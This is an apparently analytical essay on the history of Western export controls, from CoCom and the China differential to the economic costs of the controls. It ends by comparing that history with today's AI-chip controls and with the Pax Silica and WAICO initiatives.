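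The VAX was a powerful minicomputer, not a supercomputer, as Galeev and Sastry call it. They also write that the diversion directly boosted Soviet missile and aerospace design, but the containers seized in Hamburg and Helsingborg could not have helped the Soviet Union. Other equipment may have got through on earlier shipments, but that is a separate claim. The route was typical, since smugglers normally went through third countries.

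The US State Department has proposed a digital check on cargo, the "Silicon Highway", that resembles delivery verification. It would use cryptography to verify shipments and AI to assess their risk, and would let trusted cargo through customs faster, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) reported that the department had offered up to $50 million for the project, though the public listing gave its estimated funding as zero. By 17 November the outlet had been unable to confirm that anyone had received the money. Such a system might detect a container of AI chips taking an unusual route, but it would not track the chips after someone unpacked them.

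### Section 5(k): easier licences for cooperating countries

By the 1980s the problem had spread beyond Europe. Companies in South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong were making or trading advanced electronics, and none of these places belonged to CoCom. Admitting them all would have given each a veto over every change to the lists.

Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act of 1979 made the State Department responsible for negotiating export controls with other countries. In 1985 Congress added that if a country outside CoCom agreed to restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's, the Commerce Department had to license exports to it as though it were a member. Its companies could then get many American goods with fewer individual licences and less delay.

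The "comparable in practice" standard suited neutral governments because they did not have to join CoCom or endorse its aims, as long as their controls had a similar effect. It also gave importers in those countries a reason to want strict controls at home, since their access to American computers depended on those controls.

South Korea signed a memorandum on strategic goods with the United States in 1987, and Singapore began to issue import certificates around the same time. At first, neither received everything members did. By the early 1990s, Washington was treating Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Ireland, New Zealand and Hong Kong largely like CoCom members for licensing purposes. This was a considerable change for the Swiss, who in 1951 had agreed to cooperate only orally and in private.

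The effect of the reward alone is harder to judge, because American officials were also investigating diversions more aggressively after 1983, and a government that refused to cooperate could expect its companies to face more delays. The better access to American technology offered under Section 5(k) was attractive partly because Washington was making access harder for everyone else.

India received a narrower deal outside section 5(k). It bought many of its weapons from the Soviet Union and had tested a nuclear device in 1974, so American officials worried about diversion and about what India itself might do with a supercomputer. In 1984 the two governments signed a memorandum in which India gave assurances about the use and re-export of American technology. India then asked for a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon.

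After long negotiations, the United States approved the sale of a less powerful supercomputer than India had wanted, with restrictions on who could use it and for what. Cray delivered it in 1988. The assurances made the sale possible, but the restrictions and delays also encouraged India to develop its own supercomputers. It set up a government centre to do this in 1988 and unveiled the first PARAM in 1991. The PARAM combined many ordinary processors, whose export was much harder to control than that of a Cray.

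### Pax Silica and the letter of August 2026

Pax Silica is the closest current equivalent to this effort to work with countries outside a formal regime. Seven countries signed its first declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. MDDI (2025), Singapore's digital ministry, described the declaration as "non-binding". ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories by August. The initiative has since produced several documents with different signatories, and China has started an organisation of its own:

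| Document | Date | Signatories | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | States a shared commitment to secure AI supply chains |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Expresses a common purpose with the United States on AI |
| Agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | July 2026 | 29 | Creates a Chinese-led body based in Shanghai |
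| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Proposes five working groups and calls for stronger enforcement of national rules |

The European Union's experience shows why a non-binding text attracts members. In April EU governments were still divided over joining. Bertuzzi reported that one reason was a fear that American controls on AI chips could fragment the single market. The single market lets goods move freely between EU countries, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule that treated buyers in one country differently from buyers in another.

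The Commission nevertheless signed for the EU on 25 June. Its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), promised cooperation on AI and supply chains and more business for European companies, but did not mention export controls. Signing therefore ended the argument about joining, but the argument about chip controls would return if Washington asked for binding rules.

The San Francisco Declaration is closer to export controls. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it asks participants to identify sensitive technologies, including materials and know-how, and to protect them from theft and illicit transfer. India, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it, along with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed, so the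 declaration does not include the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

The declaration does not name China, but the Chinese had no doubt that it was aimed at them. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica, an American AI initiative, and WAICO, a Chinese one. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June, and three weeks later its government became a founding member of WAICO. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an October commentary from the London think tank RUSI, explains that the country wants to build an AI industry but cannot make the technology itself. Both of its national supercomputers use H200 chips from the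 American company Nvidia, and it developed one of its language models with the Chinese company 01.AI.

In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The letter warned that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" and urged governments to "choose deliberately". The draft did not mention China, but an American official told Reuters that its message was "you can't have it both ways", according to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026).

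The department had still not sent the letter by 9 November, according to Allen Alekeyev's opinion article *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026). Kazakhstan had not commented publicly and was continuing to work with both sides. Alekeyev thinks Kazakhstan offers Washington a platform for its preferred rules and Beijing a member for its new institution.

### Inducement or exclusion?

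The best evidence that exclusion worked comes from Switzerland in 1951. Switzerland had promised CoCom's members that it would keep its strategic exports at a "normal" level, and it accepted the stricter "essential" level only after the United States held back licences. Sweden also went further after American supplies slowed. But both governments had already agreed to control re-exports before the hardest pressure began, so exclusion tightened cooperation that had already started.

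Inducements worked better where Washington needed a foreign government to keep doing administrative work. A customs office has to issue certificates, check companies and answer questions for years, and officials who resent the task can do it badly without openly refusing. Under Section 5(k), countries that did this work kept their access. Finland cooperated without a formal bargain because it could buy the Western goods it needed without giving up its Soviet trade.

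In 1951 the United States also pressed neutral countries over what they sold. Linder wanted Switzerland to export fewer strategic goods, and he could accept that it would not join CoCom or publicly take sides. The draft letter would instead tell countries which organisations they could belong to. Leaving WAICO would embarrass Kazakhstan in Beijing but would not stop chips from crossing its border. Kazakhstan would help American export controls more by staying in both groups and inspecting its data centres properly than by leaving WAICO and inspecting nothing.

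The threat in the letter may also be weak, because Pax Silica does not yet offer much. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for the initiative, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that any of it had been spent. Bean supports the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but found "few tangible outcomes to date" and warned that it would suffer if partners saw no clear benefits.

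Access to American chips is a much stronger reason to cooperate. Kazakhstan had to delay its first supercomputer while it waited for an American export licence, and it now plans a data centre complex with 100,000 processors, including newer Nvidia models. Washington could offer faster licences in return for inspections and reliable records of who uses the chips, much as it offered easier licensing under section 5(k). It would still need local help to check compliance, as it did when Singaporean police assisted American agents at Megaspeed.

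## Why the allies loosened controls on China

China never joined CoCom or agreed to enforce its rules, and it remained a target until the committee closed in 1994. In 1952 the members decided to sell China less than they sold the Soviet Union, but by the end of 1985 they were selling China computers and other equipment that the Soviet Union could not legally buy.

### ChinCom and the China differential

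CoCom at first applied the same controls to China as to the Soviet bloc. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, the United States required licences for everything its companies sold to China and revoked existing ones. By the end of the year it had stopped almost all trade with China, according to *The 1983 Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (Lee, 1985). The United Nations also called for an embargo on strategic goods. The Spectator (1953) explained that the resolution used severe but general terms, and each government could decide what they meant.

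From September 1952, ChinCom gave the members a common list of export controls for China. It was longer than the Soviet list, and the gap became known as the "China differential". Galeev and Sastry describe CoCom as part of a long-term contest with a rival superpower, and ChinCom as a harsher, punitive response to China's part in the Korean War.

That purpose was harder to defend after the truce of July 1953. When CoCom cut the Soviet lists in 1954, the China embargo stayed in place, so China faced much stricter controls than the country that was arming it. This differential could also be evaded, because the Soviet Union could buy goods in the West and pass them on to China. In Parliament, the Labour politician Aneurin Bevan asked what use it was to treat trade with China separately when goods could move freely between China and the Soviet Union (Hansard's *Exports to Soviet Bloc*). He wanted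 looser controls on both countries. Selwyn Lloyd, the foreign secretary, replied that Britain favoured ending the differential.

In January 1957 Lloyd was still telling MPs that Britain had to consult its allies before relaxing the controls, though exception requests gave it "some latitude" in the meantime (Hansard (1957)). That spring a backbencher asked whether it was time to act alone. On 30 May, after three weeks of talks in ChinCom, Lloyd announced that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard). He said Britain would keep cooperating with its allies, but it had told them of the decision without waiting for their consent.

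According to the editors' note to *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, President Eisenhower told reporters on 5 June that he saw little advantage in the United States keeping the differential, though he did not call for its complete removal. The other allies followed Britain within months, and CoCom's unanimity rule could not make any government enforce a list it had rejected.

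The United States kept its own embargo for another fourteen years. It restricted about 1,100 items that communist countries could freely buy elsewhere, according to *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* (Nimmo, 1984). China bought many of them from America's allies. But Britain gained less than its exporters had hoped. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, later remarked that the British would now have to blame the Chinese communists for the low volume of trade.

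### The race to sell computers

*Computers for China* (Gong 2025) is the best account of what happened next. It covers computer sales to China from 1968 to 1980, using government archives from Japan, the United States, China and Britain, and some French records. Gong argues that the embargo gradually weakened because CoCom's members were both competitors and partners. Their companies wanted the same Chinese orders, but each government needed the others' consent to approve a sale.

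Computers were the hardest case. At a CoCom meeting in November 1968, Britain proposed looser controls on computers not meant for weapons or space exploration. The American delegation replied that computers could improve nuclear warheads and missile accuracy, and that China should get none of the models on CoCom's list. Japan had already told Washington it would not accept tighter controls on computer sales to China.

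The Americans won that argument, and in 1969 the members created a second, smaller China differential to hinder Chinese nuclear tests. Under it, they simplified licensing for exports of 42 items to the Soviet Union but not to China. The differential was awkward for Japan in 1972, when a computer company suggested that Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka take some of its machines to Beijing as gifts. His government liked the idea but could not get CoCom's approval.

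By then American policy was changing. President Nixon lifted the total embargo in April 1971 and visited China the following February. In January 1972 CoCom's members agreed to Japan's proposal to abolish ChinCom, which still existed on paper long after its special list had gone. In March 1974 Nixon ordered officials to treat computer exports to China and the Soviet Union alike. A year later the members had removed 41 of the 42 items from the second differential, leaving only computers.

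Treating China the same as the Soviet Union still left strict limits on what it could buy. In February 1975 the American manufacturer Burroughs asked to sell China a B-7700 computer, and said it was no more powerful than machines already sold to the Soviet Union. American officials refused that September because they thought it was too advanced. When Deng Xiaoping, then a vice premier, complained in December, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger explained that neither China nor the Soviet Union could buy a computer that performed ten million operations a second.

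A French sale was more successful. China needed computers to process seismic data in its search for offshore oil, and in 1974 the French and Canadian subsidiaries of the American company Control Data competed to sell China the same model. The French subsidiary won a $6.7 million contract for a Cyber 172 and its software. The machine was as sophisticated as the B-7700, but China would use it for only one purpose, so officials thought it would need fewer inspections.

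Even so, approval took seventeen months:

1. In May 1975 the French subsidiary applied for an American licence through its parent company. The French government pressed Washington for a quick decision.
2. The Chinese buyer would not say who would use the computer or how. American officials eventually agreed to accept a letter with most of this information instead of the formal statement they required from Soviet buyers.
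3. In March 1976 the Commerce Department demanded at least three years of restrictions on the computer's use, which China was unlikely to accept.
4. Control Data offered to station a technician at the site for eighteen months, with possible visits afterwards. The Chinese agreed in principle but would not give the technician unrestricted access.
5. On 20 October 1976 the United States approved the licence and dropped its objection in CoCom.

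Mao Zedong had died six weeks earlier, and American officials described the approval as a gesture of support for his successors. The computer did not arrive until September 1979.

The allies could be obstructive too. In July 1978 the United States asked CoCom to approve the sale of an IBM 370/138 to a factory in Shenyang. Japan objected that it should make the request itself, because IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine, mostly from parts made outside the United States. West Germany, which had had similar disputes over IBM's German subsidiary, agreed. The United States withdrew the request, Japan submitted it, and CoCom approved the sale. The dispute was over which government had the right to export the computer, and nobody seems to have objected to China having it.

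China's trade ministry understood these rivalries. In April 1978 it announced that it would buy from countries that had diplomatic relations with China if their terms matched American ones. It also planned to exploit the conflict between the American government and American companies eager for Chinese orders.

Gong concludes that technology sales to China increased trust among the capitalist countries, but the cases also show a good deal of suspicion. In February 1979 the State Department decided that allies should raise sensitive sales with Washington privately, at the highest political level, and avoid discussing special treatment for China in CoCom. That would have helped the allies reach agreements, but it bypassed the body that was supposed to make these decisions.

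### From equal treatment to the green line

In August 1979 Vice President Walter Mondale told Chinese leaders that the United States would ease controls on several advanced technologies. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington asked CoCom to favour China openly. Norway and the Netherlands supported the proposal at a meeting on 15 April 1980. France wanted more discussion and the release of three French sales to China that the United States had been holding up.

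American regulations sort foreign countries into lettered groups, and China's status rose quickly:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | The United States moves China from Country Group Y, which includes the Soviet Union, to its own Group P | China no longer shares the Soviet Union's licensing status |
| 1981 | The "two times" rule | The United States favours sales to China at up to twice the technical level allowed for the Soviet Union |
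| November 1983 | The United States moves China to Group V, with most of its allies | A "green zone" of seven product categories gets faster approval |
| December 1985 | CoCom's members agree a "green line" for China | Each government can license many items in 27 categories without asking the others |

The "two times" rule used the Soviet limits from before the invasion of Afghanistan as its baseline, according to *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks, 2023). China's new status in Group V was also less generous than it sounded. The group included countries as different as Britain, Syria and Iran, but only China's purchases still needed CoCom's review, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987). Goods more advanced than those in the green zone still needed case-by-case approval, and officials would refuse the most sensitive by default.

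The American changes of 1983 produced many more applications, which CoCom was not equipped to handle. In February 1985 the United States had 877 cases waiting in Paris, and 807 of them (92 per cent) were for China (Los Angeles Times' *Red Tape Snarls High-Tech Trade*). Since the United States made about 70 per cent of all requests, China must have accounted for most of the committee's work. One American official said that licences for even the simplest technology were taking a year. Another complained that China was distracting the members from the Soviet bloc.

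These delays cost companies sales. CoCom held up a Chinese order for floppy disks from the American manufacturer 3M for ten months in 1983 and 1984. The customer cancelled and bought similar disks from a West German competitor, according to Dow Jones' *High-Tech Exports to China Still Being Delayed, Despite Eased Rules* (1985).

American officials had feared that Western European governments would demand easier sales to Eastern Europe in return for faster decisions on China. Instead, France, West Germany and Britain urged Washington to loosen controls on China further. The Reagan administration did not support the option of removing China from CoCom's list of targets altogether. The members settled on the green line, which kept China on the list but let each government approve less advanced items itself.

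The green line quickly cut CoCom's workload. The United States sent the committee 237 China cases in January 1986 and 64 in August. The members later widened the green line to 30 categories. But in April 1987 China still accounted for 187 of the 250 American cases pending at CoCom, because companies kept applying to sell goods above the line, which still needed the committee's review.

Computers made up about 80 per cent of the value of American licences for China in 1986. Licence totals overstate the trade, however. In 1985 the United States approved licences for China worth $5.5 billion, but all its exports to China that year, including goods that needed no licence, came to only $3.9 billion. Several companies might each obtain a licence for the same order, and Chinese buyers sometimes ran out of foreign currency.

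### The halt after Tiananmen

On 4 June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. CoCom then stopped loosening its controls on China, and Congress imposed sanctions. But CoCom's members did not restore the old embargo or remove the green line.

CoCom had treated China better than its other target countries, but this advantage shrank, mainly because the allies loosened controls on the Soviet bloc. As communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, CoCom drew up a much shorter "core list" of controlled goods, which partly eroded China's advantage, according to a British brief (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1992). The United States now wanted to eliminate the advantage by giving the former Soviet republics better treatment than China. British officials thought the proposal was political and had no strategic basis. They also wanted controls on China to keep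 loosening for the sake of Hong Kong, which was still a British colony.

### Moscow, markets and reform

Rivalry with the Soviet Union best explains why the United States began to favour China around 1980. China opposed Soviet power in Asia, and selling it technology cost less than defending it. But rivalry cannot explain why Britain stopped applying stricter export controls to China than to the Soviet Union in 1957, when China was still a Soviet ally. Even though Beijing and Moscow had long been enemies by 1975, President Ford insisted on treating them equally because he wanted to protect his improving relations with Moscow.

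Commercial rivalry was a more constant influence, driving British pressure in the 1950s and Japanese and French pressure in the 1970s. Lee adds that by the 1960s the American embargo was hurting American companies without keeping goods from China, because foreign suppliers could provide them. Western companies wanted Soviet orders too, but their governments still became stricter with Moscow after the invasion of Afghanistan. Commercial pressure succeeded in China's case because Washington no longer had a strong security reason to resist it.

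Hopes for reform in China came later. According to Nimmo, the Reagan administration presented its 1983 rules partly as a way to help China modernise and join the world economy. Such hopes cannot explain the opening under Nixon, when Mao was still in power. They help explain why violence against Chinese protesters could stop the loosening of controls in 1989. Changing relations with Moscow may also have contributed, since Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had visited Beijing that May to repair ties and China was becoming less useful against the Soviet Union.

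The allies also thought China was too weak to be dangerous. In 1975 the CIA judged that Chinese computers were about ten years behind American ones. The Office of Technology Assessment predicted in 1987 that China would not have the economic depth of a superpower for several decades. It thought few dual-use technologies would make much difference to China's armed forces in the near term, with supercomputers among the exceptions. But in 1983 Senator Jake Garn asked how Americans could know that China would not use their own technology against them, as he believed the Soviet Union had done.

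The history of controls on China suggests that a joint embargo lasts only while its members agree on the target. When they stopped agreeing about China in 1957, the United States could withhold its own goods but could not stop its allies from selling theirs. CoCom survived another 37 years because its members still agreed about the Soviet Union. A coalition can therefore outlast a dispute over one country, though probably not if that country is its only target.

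Relaxing controls may also be easier than restoring them. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that if CoCom stopped reviewing sales to China and Beijing later turned hostile, it could be hard to persuade the members to resume the reviews.

### ChinCom as a precedent

Galeev and Sastry observe that Chinese policy discussions of today's chip controls tend to focus on ChinCom, which singled out China for punishment. They think the comparison is imperfect because Washington did not see China as a technological competitor in the 1950s. In their view, it now sees China much as it saw the Soviet Union then.

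Marks's history of the Cold War controls, written for an American audience, includes ChinCom and ends by calling for a new CoCom aimed at China. He believes the controls worked, though he concedes that China made them easier to enforce by trading so little with the West. He covers ChinCom's end in one sentence, but it matters most for his proposal because America's closest ally abandoned the stricter embargo less than five years after ChinCom began, while China was still allied with Moscow.

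## What the controls cost Western industry

The rivalry over Chinese orders was part of a wider commercial quarrel. By the 1980s, American companies were complaining that export controls were costing them sales worldwide, and that most of the customers they lost were in friendly countries.

In 1984 Congress failed to agree on how to renew the main export control law, and the National Academies set up a panel to study how the controls were affecting American industry. The panel's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Balancing the National Interest*, appeared in January 1987. Hirsch (1987), in *Export Control Policy*, credited it with spurring reformers in Washington to act.

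Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, chaired the 21-member panel. Its members included Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, and Bobby Ray Inman, a former head of the National Security Agency. In 1982 Inman had released a CIA report on a "hemorrhage" of American technology to the Soviet Union, which began the trend towards stricter rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Other members were executives at Hewlett-Packard, General Electric and the laser maker Spectra-Physics. The Defense Department, General Electric and the trade associations of the electronics, computer and chip industries helped pay for the study.

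### The $9.3 billion estimate

The panel hired an economic consultant to estimate the cost of the controls. Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, arrived at $9.3 billion for 1985:

| Component | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales to Western countries | 5.9 | The measured loss for one type of product, extended to other exports |
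| Lost sales to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 | A tenth of the allied sales there that he thought needed no licence |
| Compliance | 0.5 | A survey of exporters |
| Research that companies did not fund | 0.5 | The usual share of sales spent on research |
| Refused licences | 0.5 | The value of the refused applications |
| Lost profits | 0.5 | The usual profit on exports and foreign sales |

The first two rows add up to $7.3 billion in lost exports. At 25,800 jobs per billion dollars, that meant 188,000 fewer jobs. Finan also counted the further spending that the lost sales and research would have generated, which brought the loss of national output to $17.1 billion, or roughly 0.4 per cent.

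The largest item depends on a policy reversal on analytic instruments, which laboratories use to identify and measure substances. In April 1984 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for about half the categories of these instruments. Eight months later it reimposed controls on many of them because they contained microprocessors. By the third quarter of 1984, the decontrol had raised exports about 7 per cent above what they would otherwise have been, and a year later the renewed controls had reduced them by 12 per cent on the same basis.

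From these results, Finan assumed that licensing cost American companies 10 per cent of their sales under individual licences to CoCom countries. He raised the rate by about a quarter for other Western countries, where he judged the effect stronger. He halved the rate for exports under bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, and used a tenth of it for goods that needed no application.

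One product group is weak evidence for such a large total. Customers could often buy instruments elsewhere, but this was less true of the most advanced computers. Some buyers may also have rushed or delayed orders when the rules changed, so a steady rule could have had a smaller effect.

The estimate of lost American sales in the Soviet bloc is even weaker. Western European and Japanese companies sold the bloc about $16 billion of manufactures in 1985, while American companies sold well under $1 billion. Finan assumed that American companies would have won a tenth of the unlicensed part of this trade if everyone had followed the same rules. When he counted only licensed goods, his estimate of the loss fell from $1.4 billion to $0.1 billion.

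The smaller items partly overlap with the larger ones. Research spending and profits both come out of sales revenue, so adding all three counts some dollars twice. Including refused licences is also questionable, because Finan compared the existing system with one in which every CoCom member applied the same controls, and officials would have refused many of those sales under common rules too.

He also left out some costs, such as those from small companies never trying to export and foreign manufacturers avoiding American parts, so he thought his total was too low. The panel said its recommendations did not depend on the estimate, but newspapers led with it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reported the whole $9.3 billion as lost sales.

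Even an accurate count of lost sales would overstate the cost to the country, though the companies and workers who lost the orders were still hurt. In *Export Controls*, a study for Congress, Elwell (2000) explained that workers and factories that lose an export order can usually make something else, though less profitably. Drawing on studies of other trade restrictions, he put the national loss at between 5 and 35 per cent of the lost sales. For Finan's $7.3 billion, that would be about $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion.

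### The Defense Department's objections

Richard Perle, who oversaw export controls at the Defense Department, called the report "rich in assertion, poor in evidence", its estimate of the losses "complete rubbish" and the panel "largely interested parties". The executives and industry sponsors did have an interest, but the charge hardly fits Allen, Laird or Inman. In *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Lichenstein (1987) complained that the panel's former officials had served administrations hostile to Reagan's or had presided over weaker controls, although Inman had been deputy director of the CIA under Reagan.

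A 1985 Pentagon study examined 79 refused applications to sell advanced goods to the Soviet bloc. It estimated that approving them would have forced the United States and its allies to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence over 13 years. Officials more often put the total cost of Soviet technology gathering at $20 billion to $50 billion a year. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, nothing in the text of the Pentagon study supported that range, and the Pentagon did not supply the data behind its estimates when the Academy's panel asked for them.

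Stephen Bryen, who ran the Pentagon's technology security office, told Multinational Monitor (1987) that the burden on the defence budget was huge compared with what companies earned from the trade. But the Pentagon and Finan measured different trade. The 79 applications were for sensitive goods going directly to the Soviet bloc. About 97 per cent of American companies' licensed sales went to Western countries, and 94 per cent were of goods below the most sensitive level. Both estimates could therefore be roughly right, and the government could have dropped many controls on ordinary goods without giving up most of the military benefit.

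At a Heritage Foundation debate in July 1987, John Heinz, a Republican senator, argued for ending individual licences for less advanced goods going to reliable allies (Heinz and Bryen, 1987, *U.S. Export Policy and National Security*). Bryen's best reply was that goods sold to friendly countries did not always stay there. He described a West German customer who ran his business from a flat, ordered millions of dollars' worth of graphics workstations and sent them on to the East, passed off as burglar alarms. American officials thought the Soviets wanted the machines for designing military chips, yet they were simple enough to qualify for easy sale to China.

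### How companies lost sales

Outright refusals cost little, so the dispute was mainly about sales that no official had refused. Lichenstein pointed out that officials had refused only $58.2 million of exports on security grounds in 1984, less than 0.03 per cent of the total. Finan's figure for 1985 was more than eight times as high, probably because the two counted refusals differently, but it was still only about a twentieth of his overall estimate.

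American exporters lost some sales because licensing was slow. The Commerce Department said it took 27 days on average to process an application. Exporters, who counted from the day they posted an application to the day they received an answer, reported an average of 54. About one case in twenty took more than 100 days. One company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 spectrometer to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe, and in the meantime a West German competitor sold several similar machines to customers in the bloc. The spectrometer itself was not on the control list, but it needed a licence because it contained processors and disk drives that factories in several countries were making by the million.

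Japanese officials usually answered applications within two or three days when the customer was in a Western country. They also discussed a sale with the exporter before it applied, so the company had a good idea of the answer while it was still negotiating. An American company often had to promise a delivery date without knowing whether it could keep it. Small companies' applications took 25 per cent longer than those of large exporters, and officials were two and a half times as likely to refuse them.

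Customers also worried about what the US government might do next. Caterpillar had a contract to sell the Soviet Union 200 pipelayers for about $100 million when Reagan imposed the pipeline sanctions, and it did not get the business back after they ended. Its share of the Soviet market fell from 85 per cent in 1978 to about 15 per cent in 1984, and most of what it lost went to Komatsu of Japan. Finan's estimate excludes foreign policy sanctions like these, but a foreign buyer had little reason to care which American law stopped a delivery.

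The panel's survey of 170 American companies suggests that such worries were common. In the previous year, 52 per cent had lost sales mainly because of export controls, and 38 per cent had customers who said they would prefer a supplier outside the United States. These were the companies' own judgements, and few kept records of lost sales or knew exactly why a customer had gone elsewhere.

Foreign manufacturers could escape the American re-export rules by leaving American parts out of their designs. After the pipeline dispute, General Electric's Italian and West German licensees looked for other suppliers or began developing their own equipment. Heinz proposed letting foreign products contain up to 20 per cent American parts without a licence.

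Tighter rules for foreign distributors had a similar effect. In 1985 the Commerce Department began requiring distributors that received American goods under bulk licences to keep detailed records and accept American inspections. Within a year the companies surveyed had lost or removed 1,175 distributors, nearly a third of the total. Ordinary business reasons accounted for half of these departures, and the cost of the rules or a refusal to follow them accounted for 40 per cent. The immediate loss of sales was small because many of the distributors kept buying under other licences.

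### Satellites

The best-known case of foreign companies designing products without American parts came after CoCom had closed. In 1998, after an outcry over American companies that had helped China investigate a failed rocket launch, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, effective March 1999. European governments did not treat their own satellites this way, but under the American rules one controlled part could make a whole European satellite subject to American export controls. The French manufacturer Alcatel responded by advertising a satellite without American parts, which it could sell for launch on Chinese rockets. American officials later found that some of these satellites did contain American parts.

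The American share of the satellite manufacturing market reportedly fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005, a decline that critics of the 1998 law often cite. But 1998 was an unusually good year, because American companies were building dozens of satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks. Both networks soon went bankrupt, and demand for commercial satellites fell with the rest of the telecommunications industry. European manufacturers were also merging to form stronger competitors. The euro rose against the dollar after 2002, which increased the dollar value of European sales even when the number of satellites stayed the same.

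A survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department gives a rough idea of how much the controls contributed. American space companies blamed them for about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, when satellite manufacturers worldwide were earning about $10 billion a year. Even if every lost sale had been a satellite, the controls would account for about 6 points of the 22-point fall in market share. The survey probably missed foreign customers who never asked an American company for a bid, so the true effect may have been larger, but the controls are still unlikely to have caused most of the fall.

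### Why companies wanted equal rules

American controls went further than CoCom required. In 1987 the United States restricted 27 categories of dual-use goods that were not on the common list. Of the other members, only Canada and West Germany had national security controls of their own, on certain chemical and nuclear goods. But American exporters could ship many goods to allies under bulk licences, while West German companies, according to Bryen, needed a licence for every shipment.

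European and Japanese companies traded much more with the Soviet bloc than American companies did, so they had more to lose there when CoCom added an item to its list. Finan counted only American losses, and many of those were gains for companies in other CoCom countries. When Komatsu took Caterpillar's customers, for example, Western industry as a whole lost much less than Caterpillar did.

The panel, which had industry members, asked for common rules before it asked for looser ones, because a customer gains nothing by changing supplier if every supplier faces the same controls. Finan argued that only the controls the United States applied alone, or more strictly than its allies, harmed its companies' competitive position. The Soviet market mattered less to them. The panel calculated that even if American companies had won the same share of the bloc's imports as they had of world trade in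 manufactures, which it thought unlikely, they would have sold only $3 billion to $4 billion more.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Recommendations of the Panel* proposed a "community of common controls", in which the United States would normally restrict only what CoCom restricted. Any extra American control would expire after three years unless officials could justify it again. Countries that enforced the common rules, including some outside CoCom, could trade nearly all controlled goods with one another without American licences or re-export permits. A second National Academies panel repeated the argument in 1991, saying that security could rarely justify controls the United States applied alone.

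Common rules would have required Washington to trust allied licensing offices. That trust became harder to defend in the spring of 1987, when the propeller scandal broke. Companies could also get equal treatment through stricter rules for their competitors, which the MATCH Act would impose today on the rivals of American toolmakers.

### The cost of the chip controls

Most forecasts of the cost of today's controls come from people with a stake in the controls. ITIF (2019), whose donors include technology companies, estimated that controls on emerging technologies could reduce American companies' exports by $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion over five years and eliminate 18,000 to 74,000 jobs. The low estimate assumes that controls cut exports by 5 per cent, and the high estimate assumes 20 per cent. The fourfold difference between the estimates comes from that assumption, so the model cannot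 show how much trade controls would stop.

The toolmakers' forecasts can at least be checked. After the October 2022 rules, Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, warned investors that it could lose up to $2.5 billion in sales over the next fiscal year. Its competitor Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. Applied's total sales then rose slightly, and by fiscal 2024 China accounted for 37 per cent of them, as Chinese factories bought tools for simpler chips that the rules did not cover. Applied may have been right about the sales it had to give up, but its forecast was a poor guide to its total revenue.

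A stricter ban would leave less room for this. ASML earned nearly €9 billion in China in 2025, or 27 per cent of its revenue. That is a rough upper limit on what the MATCH Act could cost the company in a year, because the Act would not cover everything ASML sells there, and chipmakers elsewhere would buy some of the machines.

Nvidia's experience was closer to Caterpillar's. The 2025 restrictions on its H20 chip led the company to take a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and parts it could not easily sell elsewhere. After Washington allowed sales again, most of the orders did not return. The Chinese government had discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in November Nvidia reported quarterly H20 sales of only about $50 million. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had valued the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year while lobbying for access to it.

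In a 2024 study, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who had no commercial stake in the result, used share prices to estimate the cost of export controls. They found that American suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in market value after the government restricted exports to their Chinese customers. That figure reflects investors' expectations, which can be wrong, but the study also found lower profits and employment at the affected companies.

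Companies often argue that lost revenue will reduce their research and so weaken the technological lead the controls are meant to protect. Finan estimated that the controls of 1985 reduced research spending in the industries he studied by only 1 to 2 per cent. Nvidia's research budget grew in the fiscal year when it lost most of its Chinese sales, because demand elsewhere was strong. The argument is more convincing for toolmakers, because they depend more on China and the loss would hurt them most in a downturn.

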